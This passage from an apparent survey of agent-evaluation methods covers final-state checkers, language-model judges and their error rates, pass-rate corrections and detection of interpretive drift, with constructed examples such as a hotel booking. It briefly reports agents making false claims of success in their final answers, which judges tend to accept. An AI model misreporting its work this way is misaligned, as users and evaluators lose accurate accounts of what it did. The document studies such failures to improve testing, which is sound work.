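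Inspect Evals' developers found a similar gap in the original banking code. One tool is meant to file a report about a wrong interest payment, but it saved nothing because the database had no table for such reports. The developers added the table and state that scoring doesn't change, since the same code builds both the agent's database and the goal database. That is true for an agent that files the report, but an agent that forgets to file it would have matched the goal state in the original code and doesn't match it in the repaired version.

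### Damage that the agent repairs

If an agent cancels the wrong meeting and then restores it, a check of the final state may find nothing wrong. Styles and colleagues consider this an advantage. In their example, an agent tries to create a task on the "Front End" board, gets an error because the board's name is "Front end", and tries again. The first attempt did no harm, but a checker that required an exact list of calls would have failed the agent for it.

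Gaia2 is designed to distinguish an agent that corrected itself from one that was right the first time, partly for safety. If an agent creates a calendar event in the wrong place and then repairs it with another write action, its number of write actions no longer matches the reference solution's, so it fails. This seems harsh for a private calendar, but it would be reasonable if 50 guests had all received the wrong invitation.

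*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) measures the damage that remains after database recovery. The researchers plant records in a database to detect damage, give an agent a maintenance task, and run the database's own recovery procedure once the agent has finished. Their main measure counts an episode as harmful only if planted records are still missing or altered after recovery, apart from changes the task required. They separately record the damage before recovery and any attempts at destructive commands, including failed ones. Before the experiment, they damaged each database on purpose to confirm that the checker detected it.

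When to check the state depends on whether an error could harm someone before it is corrected. A lost table that an administrator can restore in a minute is only a nuisance, but an email can't be unsent. If the state includes a log of sent messages, a wrong email stays in the final state, and even an ordinary whole-state comparison will catch it.

### What the number of write actions predicts

On the airline tasks, each extra or missing write cut Claude Sonnet 4's odds of passing by 96 per cent, the largest effect that Cuadron and colleagues found among three models and two domains. If M is the number of write actions in a run and N the number of other actions, the two distances from a successful reference run are:

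d_write = |M(run) − M(reference)|

d_other = |N(run) − N(reference)|

They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of passing change when one distance increases by one and the other stays the same. The odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing.

| Model and domain | Fall in odds per extra or missing write | Fall in odds per extra or missing other action |
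|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 65% | 1% (not significant) |
| GPT-5, airline | 87% | 4% (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Thinking, shop | 55% | 2% (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shop | 92% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 96% | 19% |

(The abstract and the introduction assign the 96 per cent to the shop and the 92 per cent to the airline, but the results table and the discussion of it have them as shown here.)

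A 96 per cent fall in the odds of passing means a smaller fall in the success rate. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of passing, its odds are 9 to 1. One extra or missing write multiplies those odds by 0.04, which reduces them to 0.36 to 1, a chance of about 26 per cent. One extra or missing read multiplies the original 9 to 1 by 0.81, which leaves a chance of about 88 per cent.

Cuadron and colleagues infer that failures come mainly from errors in write actions, though writes make up only 14 to 18 per cent of an agent's steps, and they recommend concentrating safeguards there. The advice is sensible, since writes do things like cancel a customer's flight. But their regression is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because whether a run passes depends mainly on the final database, which reads don't change. Even an agent that added calls at random would produce a large effect for writes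 and almost none for reads.

The scoring rule alone can't explain some of the results. The same checker scored all three models, yet in the shop an extra or missing write hurt Claude's results much more than Qwen's. Perhaps the tools rejected more of Qwen's extra writes, and rejected writes do no harm. The three significant effects of reads also need another explanation, because a read can't directly cause a failed check. An agent that reads much more than necessary may be confused, which would also lead it to make mistakes elsewhere.

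The distances also depend only on how many actions the agent took, not on what those actions did. An agent that refunds the wrong card fails, but its distance is zero because it made the right number of writes. The regression therefore misses one of the most common ways to get a write action wrong.

An agent that opens another customer's file harms that customer's privacy without changing the final state of the database. To find out how much reads matter to users, researchers would need to judge agents on more than the database.

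### Choosing a checker

Whole-state comparison is the best choice if the test author can list every acceptable final database. The author doesn't have to judge which side effects matter, because the agent fails if it makes any unexpected change. Mei Davis's return is a suitable case because her instruction and the shop's policy allow only one correct final database.

If there are too many acceptable final states to list, the test author should combine assertions with a set of permitted changes. For a traveller who needs to reach Chicago by evening, the assertions could require one new booking that arrives before six and a charge equal to its fare, and any other change would fail the run. The test author then has to check the permitted changes against deliberately wrong runs, because a careless rule can allow damage that comparison with a single goal state would have caught.

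Targeted assertions are safe to use alone only where an unintended change can't hurt anyone. If an action could do harm before the agent reverses it, the checker also needs the record of write actions.

One task can need more than one of these checks. Any phone settings that give John Smith a signal are acceptable, so assertions are enough to check his phone. But an unwanted change to the telephone company's records can cost him money, so a better checker would also compare those records with a goal state.

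## Judging the conversation with a language model

A correct final state doesn't show whether Mei Davis agreed to return her water bottle, whether the agent gave her the true reason for refusing the exchange, or whether it made her repeat her postcode three times. To find out, testers have to check the conversation itself, and many use a language model to do it.

### From fixed strings to a judge with tools

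A search for required text, like the one Yao and colleagues use for the two sums in the Mei Davis task, needs the least judgement. But an agent that swapped the sums would pass, and Mei Davis would think the exchange saved her more than it did. A rule that requires the whole answer to match can reject a correct answer. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails, because the rule accepts only the name by itself.

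Task authors can also write a statement in ordinary language and have a model decide whether it is true of the conversation. An example from Barres and colleagues is "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". For Mei Davis, the statement could be that she agreed to the return before the agent made it. The author has already decided what matters, so the model only has to answer one narrow question.

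An itemised rubric is a longer list of such statements, often with points for each. A model can write the rubric too. It does so in the Universal Verifier, a judge for agents that use websites, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. Their judge gives each run a process score:

process score = points earned ÷ points available

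Only criteria that apply count towards the process score. Suppose the user wants organic blueberries, but will accept ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. If organic ones are in stock, the criterion for ordinary blueberries doesn't count. The judge gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password earns a full process score but fails on the outcome.

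A judge can instead read the whole trajectory and answer one broad question, such as whether the agent succeeded. It then has to work out what the user needed. This lets it accept a solution nobody foresaw, but it may overlook a requirement. If the judge has tools, it can look for evidence outside the trajectory, for example by opening a file or querying the database.

### What to put in front of the judge

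The designer of a judge has to decide whether to show it the agent's final answer. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, withhold the answer from their judge, WebJudge, because agents often make false claims there and judges tend to accept them. They trace many false passes by an earlier judge, WebVoyager, to such claims. Withholding the answer makes sense when testing whether the agent did the work, but a judge checking whether the agent told the user the truth needs both the answer and the tool results to compare.

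Giving a judge more evidence doesn't always make it more accurate. Lù and colleagues gave a judge built on GPT-4o mini a screenshot of the last web page, a text description of the page's structure, or both. When it passed a run, it was right 64.5 per cent of the time with only the screenshot and 62.1 per cent of the time with both. Xue and colleagues found that judges that looked at every screenshot, or at only the last one, agreed less with people as runs got longer. WebJudge rates each screenshot for relevance and keeps only the most relevant, and its agreement with people held up fairly well even at 80 steps. Customer-service runs have no screenshots, but dozens of long tool results could cause the same problem.

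A list of changes to the database would also help a judge, which otherwise has to work out from the tool calls what the agent changed. The judge needs the private instruction to know what the user wanted, but may then blame the agent for ignoring a wish that the simulated user never mentioned. If the model playing Mei Davis didn't say that she prefers the larger saving, an agent that made the exchange would have given her the wrong outcome through no fault of its own. It is safer to ask the judge both whether the user got what she wanted and whether the agent could have known what that was.

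With a reference solution, the judge doesn't need to solve the task itself. But a judge that treats the reference as the only right answer will reject good alternatives, such as refunding the customer to a gift card when they were happy with that.

Splitting the verdict into criteria makes it harder for a judge to overlook a requirement, if the criteria are good. Rosset and colleagues found that models invent requirements the user never stated, and that overlapping criteria penalize one mistake several times. When a model wrote and scored the rubric in one step, it fitted the criteria to what the agent had done. They therefore have the model write the rubric from the task alone, before it is given the run. They informally estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in their judge's agreement with people. A judge can still get narrow criteria wrong. Jain and Sandhu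 graded simulated users one criterion at a time and found that their judge often didn't notice when the user had failed to take an action.

### How often judges agree with people

To validate a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels. Sensitivity is the share of good runs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad runs that it fails. Precision is the share of passed runs that are good. The labels usually come from people who read the trajectory, and they may rate a run differently from someone who used the agent.

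Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs from four models working on websites, and six experts labelled them. Where two experts labelled the same runs, they agreed on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3 per cent of the time. The most precise of the 12 judges tested, built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8 per cent, so about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. In one of these, the user had asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent put it in the shopping cart and stopped. The websites' official rules had a precision of 83.8 per cent but passed only 55.9 per cent of the successful runs, while the GPT-4o judge passed 83.1 per cent.

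Xue and colleagues did better on the same trajectories with WebJudge, which lists the key requirements of the task, selects screenshots and then gives a verdict. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, it had a precision of 82.0 per cent, though it rejected many good runs. They also tried it on their own test, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 real websites. At least two people labelled each run from the six agents tested, and a third settled disagreements. WebJudge's verdicts matched the human labels 85.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 82.3 to 89.3 per cent depending on the agent.

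Rosset and colleagues later compared their own judge and two older ones with outside annotators on 106 runs from Online-Mind2Web. They also replaced the models in the older judges with GPT-5.2, the model their own judge uses.

| Judge | Model | Bad runs it passed | Good runs it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% |
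| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

With the newer model, both older judges passed fewer bad runs and failed more good ones. Rosset and colleagues call the overall improvement modest and credit their design for the rest of the Universal Verifier's advantage. The design does seem to matter, but they understate the effect of the newer model, which raised WebVoyager's accuracy on these runs from 48 to 74 per cent. The Universal Verifier reached 88 per cent. The figures imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs were good, so one run changes the last column by about six points. On another 140 runs, the Universal Verifier passed only 1 per cent of the bad ones, but the researchers had used those runs to develop it.

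The study also casts some doubt on human labels. After the outside annotators read the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6 per cent of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. They may have missed failures the first time, or the judge's reasoning may have swayed them. The researchers also applied their own guidelines to 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful, and rejected eight. Some of a judge's apparent errors are therefore disagreements about what success means.

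#### Giving the judge tools

The idea of a judge that inspects the agent's work goes back at least to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on 55 programming tasks with 365 requirements. Three human evaluators disagreed on about 10 to 30 per cent of their verdicts, then debated until they reached a consensus. A judge that could examine the finished files matched the consensus about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for an ordinary judge.

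Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested the idea more widely, on 516 trajectories from 155 tasks. For the database, file and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state, then let the judge explore it. They scored the judges by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so a stronger model without tools can do about as well as weaker ones with them. More reasoning didn't reliably help, since GPT-5 mini did better at its medium reasoning setting than at its high one.

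The gains were largest for presentations, at 31 and 25 points, and smallest for database tasks, which are the closest to customer service, at 2 and 6 points. Perhaps this is because a trajectory records database commands and their results as text, which gives a judge most of what it needs, whereas the layout of a slide is hard to reconstruct from a list of clicks. For tests like τ-bench, where code can compare the databases anyway, such small gains are a weak reason to use a judge with tools.

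### Rules, honesty and unwanted actions

Most of these figures concern whether an agent finished its task, which a state check can often establish. Less evidence exists on the questions a state check cannot answer, and much of it is discouraging.

*PROBE* (2026), a study of whether agents comply with policies, compares a language-model judge with human annotators on policies that require some interpretation. The annotators disagreed on only one case, so the policies were clear enough to them. In the remaining 207 cases, they found violations in 20 per cent and the judge found them in 77 per cent. The judge missed only four real violations but raised 121 false alarms, so about three-quarters of the violations it reported were not real.

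AgentRewardBench also had the judges assess whether an agent had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects. The judge built on GPT-4o mini was right in only about 7 per cent of the runs it flagged for this. When given a text description of the page, it was right in 79 per cent of the runs it flagged because the agent kept repeating the same actions, but it missed more than half of the runs where this happened.

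On honesty, *AgentLTL* (2026) compares two ways of checking whether the tool results support an agent's answer. One is a formal check, and the other is a DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge that reads the full record of tool calls. They agreed on 77.6 per cent of 1,917 runs, which sounds respectable. But the formal check found support for only 20.9 per cent of the answers and the judge for only 6.4 per cent. Two graders who handed out verdicts at random in those proportions would agree about 75.4 per cent of the time, mostly by both saying no. Cohen's kappa measures how much better than chance the agreement is:

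κ = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (.776 − .754) ÷ (1 − .754), or about .09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The figures imply that fewer than four in ten of the answers the judge accepted had passed the formal check, which doesn't fit *AgentLTL*'s inference that the judge treats passing the check as necessary but not sufficient. Neither method's verdicts come from humans, so the disagreement doesn't show which method was wrong, but they can't both be good measures of the same thing.

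#### A judge with nowhere to put its findings

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in 100 conversations, while the company's automatic check flagged none of them. In an earlier batch, the check had caught two of nine recurring problems.

The language model behind the check detected more problems than this suggests. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the shopping cart or order confirmation. Its rubric had only three categories: the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. It put 113 of the 114 notes under tone of voice. The final pass or fail depended only on crashes and a few hard-coded conditions, not on the rubric scores. Some of the notes may have been false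 alarms, but nobody could act on the correct ones.

In one conversation, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy halfway through an order, then asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would first check the cart for dairy. A judge that scores only the tone of the last reply can't detect a skipped check, so it needs the whole conversation and a rubric that includes whether the agent checked the cart.

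### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

A tester who knows how often a judge errs can correct the pass rate. The judge passes most of the good conversations and some of the bad ones, so if θ is the true pass rate:

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

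*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language models used as judges. Its example is a judge with a sensitivity of .9 and a specificity of .7, which means it passes 90 per cent of good conversations and fails 70 per cent of bad ones. If this judge passes 70 per cent of all conversations, the estimated share of good ones is (.7 + .7 − 1) ÷ (.9 + .7 − 1), or 67 per cent. This matches a direct count: if 200 of 300 conversations are good, the judge passes 180 of them and 30 of the 100 bad ones, which makes 210, or 70 per cent.

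The correction is small here because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. They would cancel exactly at a true rate of 75 per cent. The same judge would give 42 per cent to an agent with a true rate of 20 per cent, and 87 per cent to one with a true rate of 95 per cent. It makes weak agents look much better than they are and strong agents somewhat worse, so it understates progress.

The tester has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human labels, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge has scored 1,000 conversations, and people have separately labelled 100 good ones and 100 bad ones to measure its errors. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95 per cent interval of about 57 to 76 per cent around the 67 per cent. Judging more conversations would narrow the interval only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

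#### Why the labels have to come from the same test

Taking the error rates from somebody else's validation study would save labelling. The next table does this for an observed pass rate of 70 per cent. It includes the GPT-5.2 judge from *D3-Gym* (2026), a collection of data-analysis tasks. That judge agreed with a human on 48 of 52 outputs and wrongly failed the other four.

| Source of the error rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate |
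|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' example | .90 | .70 | 67% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini, on websites | .88 | .60 | 63% |
| *D3-Gym*, on data analysis | .87 | 1.00 | 80% |
| Universal Verifier, on websites | .69 | .92 | 102% |

The Universal Verifier's error rates can't be right for a test on which it passes 70 per cent of runs, because they give an impossible estimate of more than 100 per cent. The other estimates could mislead a tester more easily, because they look reasonable even if they are wrong. *D3-Gym* and the Universal Verifier both use GPT-5.2, so knowing which model a judge uses isn't enough to tell which error rates apply.

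Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if the share of good conversations changes, as long as the judge's error rate on good conversations and its error rate on bad ones both stay the same. These rates can easily change with the domain. In a bad shop conversation, the agent may send the wrong item, while in a bad airline conversation, it may misread a baggage rule that the judge misreads too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to 65,704 pairs of comments about scientific papers, using error rates from 164 labelled pairs. It lists constant error rates among its assumptions, and this assumption has to be checked even within one project.

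If a judge is barely better than chance, the denominator is close to zero, and small mistakes in the error rates have a large effect on the estimate. The judge in *PROBE* recognised about 90 per cent of violations and about 27 per cent of compliant cases. It reported violations in 77 per cent of cases, which the formula corrects to the true figure of 20 per cent. If the tester had put the rate for compliant cases at 30 per cent, the estimate would have been 33 per cent. When a check flags nothing, as in the coffee company's 100 conversations, its flag rate can't distinguish a perfect agent from a useless check.

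### Comparing agents with the same judge

A judge can be biased and still rank agents correctly. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same for agents A and B, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The judge then makes the gap between the agents look smaller but doesn't change their order, as long as it is better than chance. If it errs more often on one agent's work than on the other's, the order can change. This happened with the runs that Lù and colleagues collected on WebArena, a group of imitation websites. The table gives success rates in per cent.

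| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The experts scored GPT-4o 9 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL. The judge overrated Qwen by 19 points and GPT-4o by only 8, so it ranked Qwen higher. The official rules underrated both models, but GPT-4o by more, so they also ranked Qwen higher. Two checkers can therefore agree on a wrong ranking even when one scores too high and the other too low.

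Correcting a judge's scores for two agents with one shared set of error rates can make the comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points better, but a Mistral Large judge put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting with shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was .38 for Qwen's answers but .09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points for the difference.

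Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels:

estimate = human pass rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the test − judge's pass rate in the sample)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, and the estimate then relies on the human labels. For the biology questions, the estimate put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference. The method also needs a labelled sample for each agent, which removes some of the savings from using a judge. A developer who releases a new agent every month would need to label some of its conversations every month.

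### Rules or judges

Unlike a model judge, rules give the same verdict every time. Xue and colleagues ran a GPT-4o version of WebJudge three times with its randomness set to zero, and the agents' success rates still varied, with an average standard deviation of 1.1 points. Changing the model affects the verdicts far more. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model reviewed 150 runs to decide whether the benchmark's verdict was right and, if not, what had gone wrong. They disagreed on 74. People then reviewed all 74, plus 30 of the runs on which the models agreed, since two models can make the same mistake.

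Rules reject solutions that their author didn't foresee, but how often depends on what they check. Code is better than a language-model judge at checking a database but worse at interpreting text. The official rules in AgentRewardBench missed 44 per cent of successful runs, some of them because of wording. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a test of agents that operate ordinary software, the coded checker reads the exact state of each program. It matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a language-model judge with the same checklist.

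Many questions about a conversation can be split between code and a language model judge. To check whether Mei Davis consented to the return, for example, code can find the call to the return tool and pick out the messages that came before it. The judge then only has to decide whether she said yes.

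## Detecting a change in how the agent reads the request

Interpretive drift is a gradual change, during an episode, in what the agent takes the user's request to mean. A judge can find the message in which Mei Davis agreed to her return, but it is harder to notice that an agent has started working towards something slightly different from what the user asked for, because each message may look reasonable by itself.

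In a constructed example, a user asks a hotel agent for the cheapest refundable room in Porto for three nights, because she may have to cancel her trip. Over the next ten turns, they discuss parking, breakfast, a late arrival and which rooms are quiet. The agent's summaries of her request change from "cheapest refundable room" to "best price". In the twelfth turn, the agent sorts rooms by price without filtering for refundable rates and offers the first result, at €80. She accepts. The room happens to be refundable, so the final database matches the goal state and the agent passes.

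### What counts as drift

Other things can go wrong in the same conversation, and one of the cases below isn't a mistake at all.

| Case | What happens at the hotel |
|---|---|
| Interpretive drift | The agent now takes the request to be for the cheapest room |
| Forgotten fact | It still wants a refundable room but searches the wrong dates |
| Broken rule | It finds the right room but books it without the confirmation that the policy requires |
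| User changes her mind | She says she no longer needs a refund, and the agent rightly drops the filter |

*Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) has a formal test for the last case. If S_pre is the set of things the user has committed to before a message and S_post the set afterwards, she has changed her mind when

S_pre ⊈ S_post

Withdrawing "refundable" counts as a change because it removes a requirement from the user's set, while asking for parking as well only adds one. A tester can check the agent's reading of the request the same way. If "refundable" is missing from the agent's set of requirements but still in the user's, the agent has drifted.

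Drift and forgetting are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates agents whose goal is missing from their later context from agents that still have the goal in context but no longer connect it to the thing it is about. The hotel agent might have lost the word "refundable" when its software trimmed the conversation, or it might have started applying the word to the parking fee. It would book the same room either way, but the two problems need different fixes, and a single drift score doesn't show which problem the agent has.

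Published figures on "drift" measure several different things. The text-to-SQL study uses "intent drift" to mean that the user changes her mind. Other researchers use the same term when an agent keeps following a wish the user has withdrawn. "Goal drift" usually means that the agent departs from an objective in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it.

### How a correct ending hides the change

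The hotel agent passed because both readings of the request led to the same room. How often this happens depends on the database. Suppose an agent would otherwise pass every task but drops a requirement in 20 per cent of its episodes, and in 80 per cent of the tasks the cheapest room is refundable anyway. If the two are independent, its pass rate falls by only

.20 × (1 − .80) = .04

An agent that misreads one user in five would score 96 per cent.

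The simulated user doesn't object either, because she can't see the search and the agent's offer didn't mention the terms of the rate. If her guidelines forbid volunteering details, she won't repeat that the room has to be refundable. A more talkative simulated user would have corrected the agent, and the drift would not have affected the score.

If the €80 room had not been refundable, the agent would have scored zero, just as it would have for booking the wrong date. The tester would still have to find the turn in which the agent stopped looking for a refundable rate.

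### Two databases that tell the readings apart

A task author can build a second database in which the two readings end differently. For the hotel, one changed field is enough.

| Room | Price | Database A | Database B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtyard | €80 | Refundable | Not refundable |
| Garden | €90 | Refundable | Refundable |

An agent that looks for the cheapest refundable room books Courtyard in A and Garden in B. One that looks for the cheapest room books Courtyard in both and fails in B.

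This problem also arises in testing programs that turn questions into database queries, where a query with the wrong meaning can return the right answer on one database by luck. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020) runs each query on a small set of databases chosen to distinguish the correct query from slightly altered versions of it. A tester could similarly replay the hotel agent's last search on database B without holding another conversation. This works only if the agent leaves the selection to the search tool. If the agent fetches every room and picks one itself, it has to choose again from the rooms in database B.

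*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies pairing to conversations. Each of its 180 scenarios has two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan is right in both. In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. He should review her slides if she can attend and present in her place if she can't, but only Maya knows whether she can. An agent that makes the same offer in both versions must fail at least one of them.

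The 13 models tested reached a plan that worked and matched the conversation in 20.4 to 82.5 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. A language-model judge rated some conversations at least eight out of ten for achieving the goal, but 36 per cent of those failed this stricter check. These failures don't measure drift, since Leo may never have found out whether Maya could attend. But the same design would expose an agent that asked, got the answer and later lost track of it.

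Pairing is useful only if the two readings lead to different outcomes, which the test's author can check before running any agent. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, use the original test's checker on both the user's true request and the distorted version she expresses. They keep a distortion only if it affects the outcome as intended. For example, leaving out a requirement should allow more solutions or otherwise change the result.

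This method requires a second goal state and twice as many runs. The test writer also has to guess which requirement the agent will lose track of, because comparing databases A and B won't show that an agent forgot about the parking. Changing the field may also affect the result. If the search results in B label the Courtyard room "not refundable", the label may remind the agent of a requirement it would have missed in A.

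Two separate runs can also differ by chance, so an agent that fails in B may have drifted only in that conversation. The tester can reduce this problem by saving one episode after the eleventh turn and continuing it with each database, as long as the agent hasn't yet seen the field that differs.

### Checks before the end

The hotel agent's tool calls already contain some evidence of a change in how it reads the request. If it filtered for refundable rates in the third turn but not in the twelfth, code can detect the difference, and reading a finished trajectory can't affect what the agent did. A dropped filter is weak evidence by itself, though, because the agent may be comparing the terms of each room instead.

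Each run reaches the same points by a different route, so the tester can't rely on checking at a fixed turn, such as turn six. *DynaRev* (2026), a test for agents that use websites, uses milestones to time changes to the user's request. These are stages that any successful run must reach, whatever the agent clicks on the way. A tester could also use them to decide when to check how the agent reads the request. In the hotel example, a suitable milestone would be when the agent has a list of available rooms.

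In *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, the simulated user tracks wishes it left out of its first message. Each wish ends with a status that records whether the agent fulfilled it unprompted, learned of it by asking, or had to be told. The hotel agent knew from the start that the room had to be refundable, so a status showing where its knowledge came from would not reveal drift. To detect that, the tester would have to keep checking a wish after it had its status.

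### Asking the agent what it is looking for

A more direct method is to ask the agent at set turns what the user wants. If the question and answer stay in the conversation, they remind the agent of the request and may correct the drift the tester is trying to detect. The tester should therefore copy the conversation, ask the question in the copy and then discard the copy. Each question requires one extra model call.

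*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current intent after every turn in a set of maths conversations, and a second model graded its answers.

| Change in the user's request | Correct, one change | Correct, two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a detail | 99% | 98% |
| Revises a detail | 98% | 96% |
| Moves to a related task | 89% | 82% |

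The model tracked new and revised details almost perfectly. It did worse when the user moved on to another task and some of the earlier details still applied.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. In a separate experiment with database questions, Tack and colleagues had the software restate the full, correct intent at every turn. In conversations where the user changed tasks, this raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent, still below the 80 per cent it scored when it got the whole question at once.

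An agent can state the right goal and still act on a different one, which is a good reason to ask for its plan instead. After each turn, Kang and colleagues ask the agent which plan it would record if the conversation ended there. They keep the answer out of the conversation and check it against both versions of the scenario. Once Maya has said whether she can attend, Leo's plan should fit the version that matches her answer and not the other one. They use these answers to train an agent, but a tester could use them to find the turn where a correct plan became wrong. The hotel agent would have to name the room it would book now, which is harder to get right from the opening message alone than the goal is.

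### Users who reveal or revise their wishes late

The simulated user can also make a request harder for the agent to interpret by holding back part of it at first. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split each of 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as programming, maths and summarising, into pieces. In one maths problem, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he needs 60 and two melt every 15 minutes.

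The experiment covered more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. On average, the models performed 39 per cent worse when they got the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they got the complete instruction. (A figure caption in the paper gives 35 per cent, but the results table supports 39.) When the models got all the pieces in a single message, they did 95 per cent as well as with the original, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop. Performance fell this much even though the rules favoured the models. A conversation ended in success as soon as any attempt was correct, so a model that answered after every message had several chances.

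The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong answers. The hotel agent had almost the opposite problem, since it started with the right reading of the request and then moved away from it. A test that reveals details late mostly measures whether an agent can update its reading, and is much less informative about whether it can keep a correct one.

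*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes Laban and colleagues' emphasis on models becoming unreliable. It attributes the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and reduces the drop by having a second model rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. A result from Laban and colleagues suggests that both explanations are partly right. Across four of their tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the complete instruction and 59.1 when it received the instruction in pieces. Adding a final message that repeated every piece raised the score to 76.6, recovering about half of the loss.

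Newer models cope better with details that merely arrive late, at least in maths. Tack and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's score fell only from 99 to 96 per cent when the user added two details after the first message. This test was easier than the one by Laban and colleagues, which revealed every piece of the request separately, but in 2025 even splitting an instruction in two was enough to make GPT-4o unreliable. GPT-5.5's score dropped to 80.5 per cent when the user made two additions, two revisions and two changes of task.

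An agent can fail such a test without misreading the request. GPT-5.1 solved 72 per cent of a set of programming tasks when it had the full request, but none of them after six changes. It failed then because it used up its allowance of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through the code. A tester who saw only the scores might conclude that it had completely lost track of what the user wanted.

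#### Preferences the user only hints at

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can build up a correct initial reading of the request. A simulated traveller starts with a vague request for bookings such as flights, hotels and restaurants, and only hints at its preferences. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight says that a packed schedule makes short transit times preferable. The traveller gives a hint when the agent asks a relevant question, or unprompted after several turns without progress.

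When the 11 models could make only one choice for each part of the trip, they picked an acceptable option about 22 per cent of the time on average. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4, learned 26 per cent of the users' preferences by asking. These models are from mid-2025, and current ones would probably do better.

A second set of results is more relevant to drift. When agents could offer several options for each part of the trip and were scored on the best one, GPT-4o included an acceptable option 72.5 per cent of the time, even though only 15 per cent of the traveller's preferences had come up in its conversations. Like the hotel agent, it mostly succeeded without knowing what the traveller wanted.

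Zhang, Chao and colleagues count such cases separately. On a simulated shopping site, one agent passed 54.8 per cent of tasks, but in 31.4 per cent of all tasks it passed without finding out everything the user had left unsaid. This count is easy to add to an existing test because the task's author already knows which details the first message omits, but it requires a simulated user that doesn't volunteer them early.

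#### Wishes the user takes back

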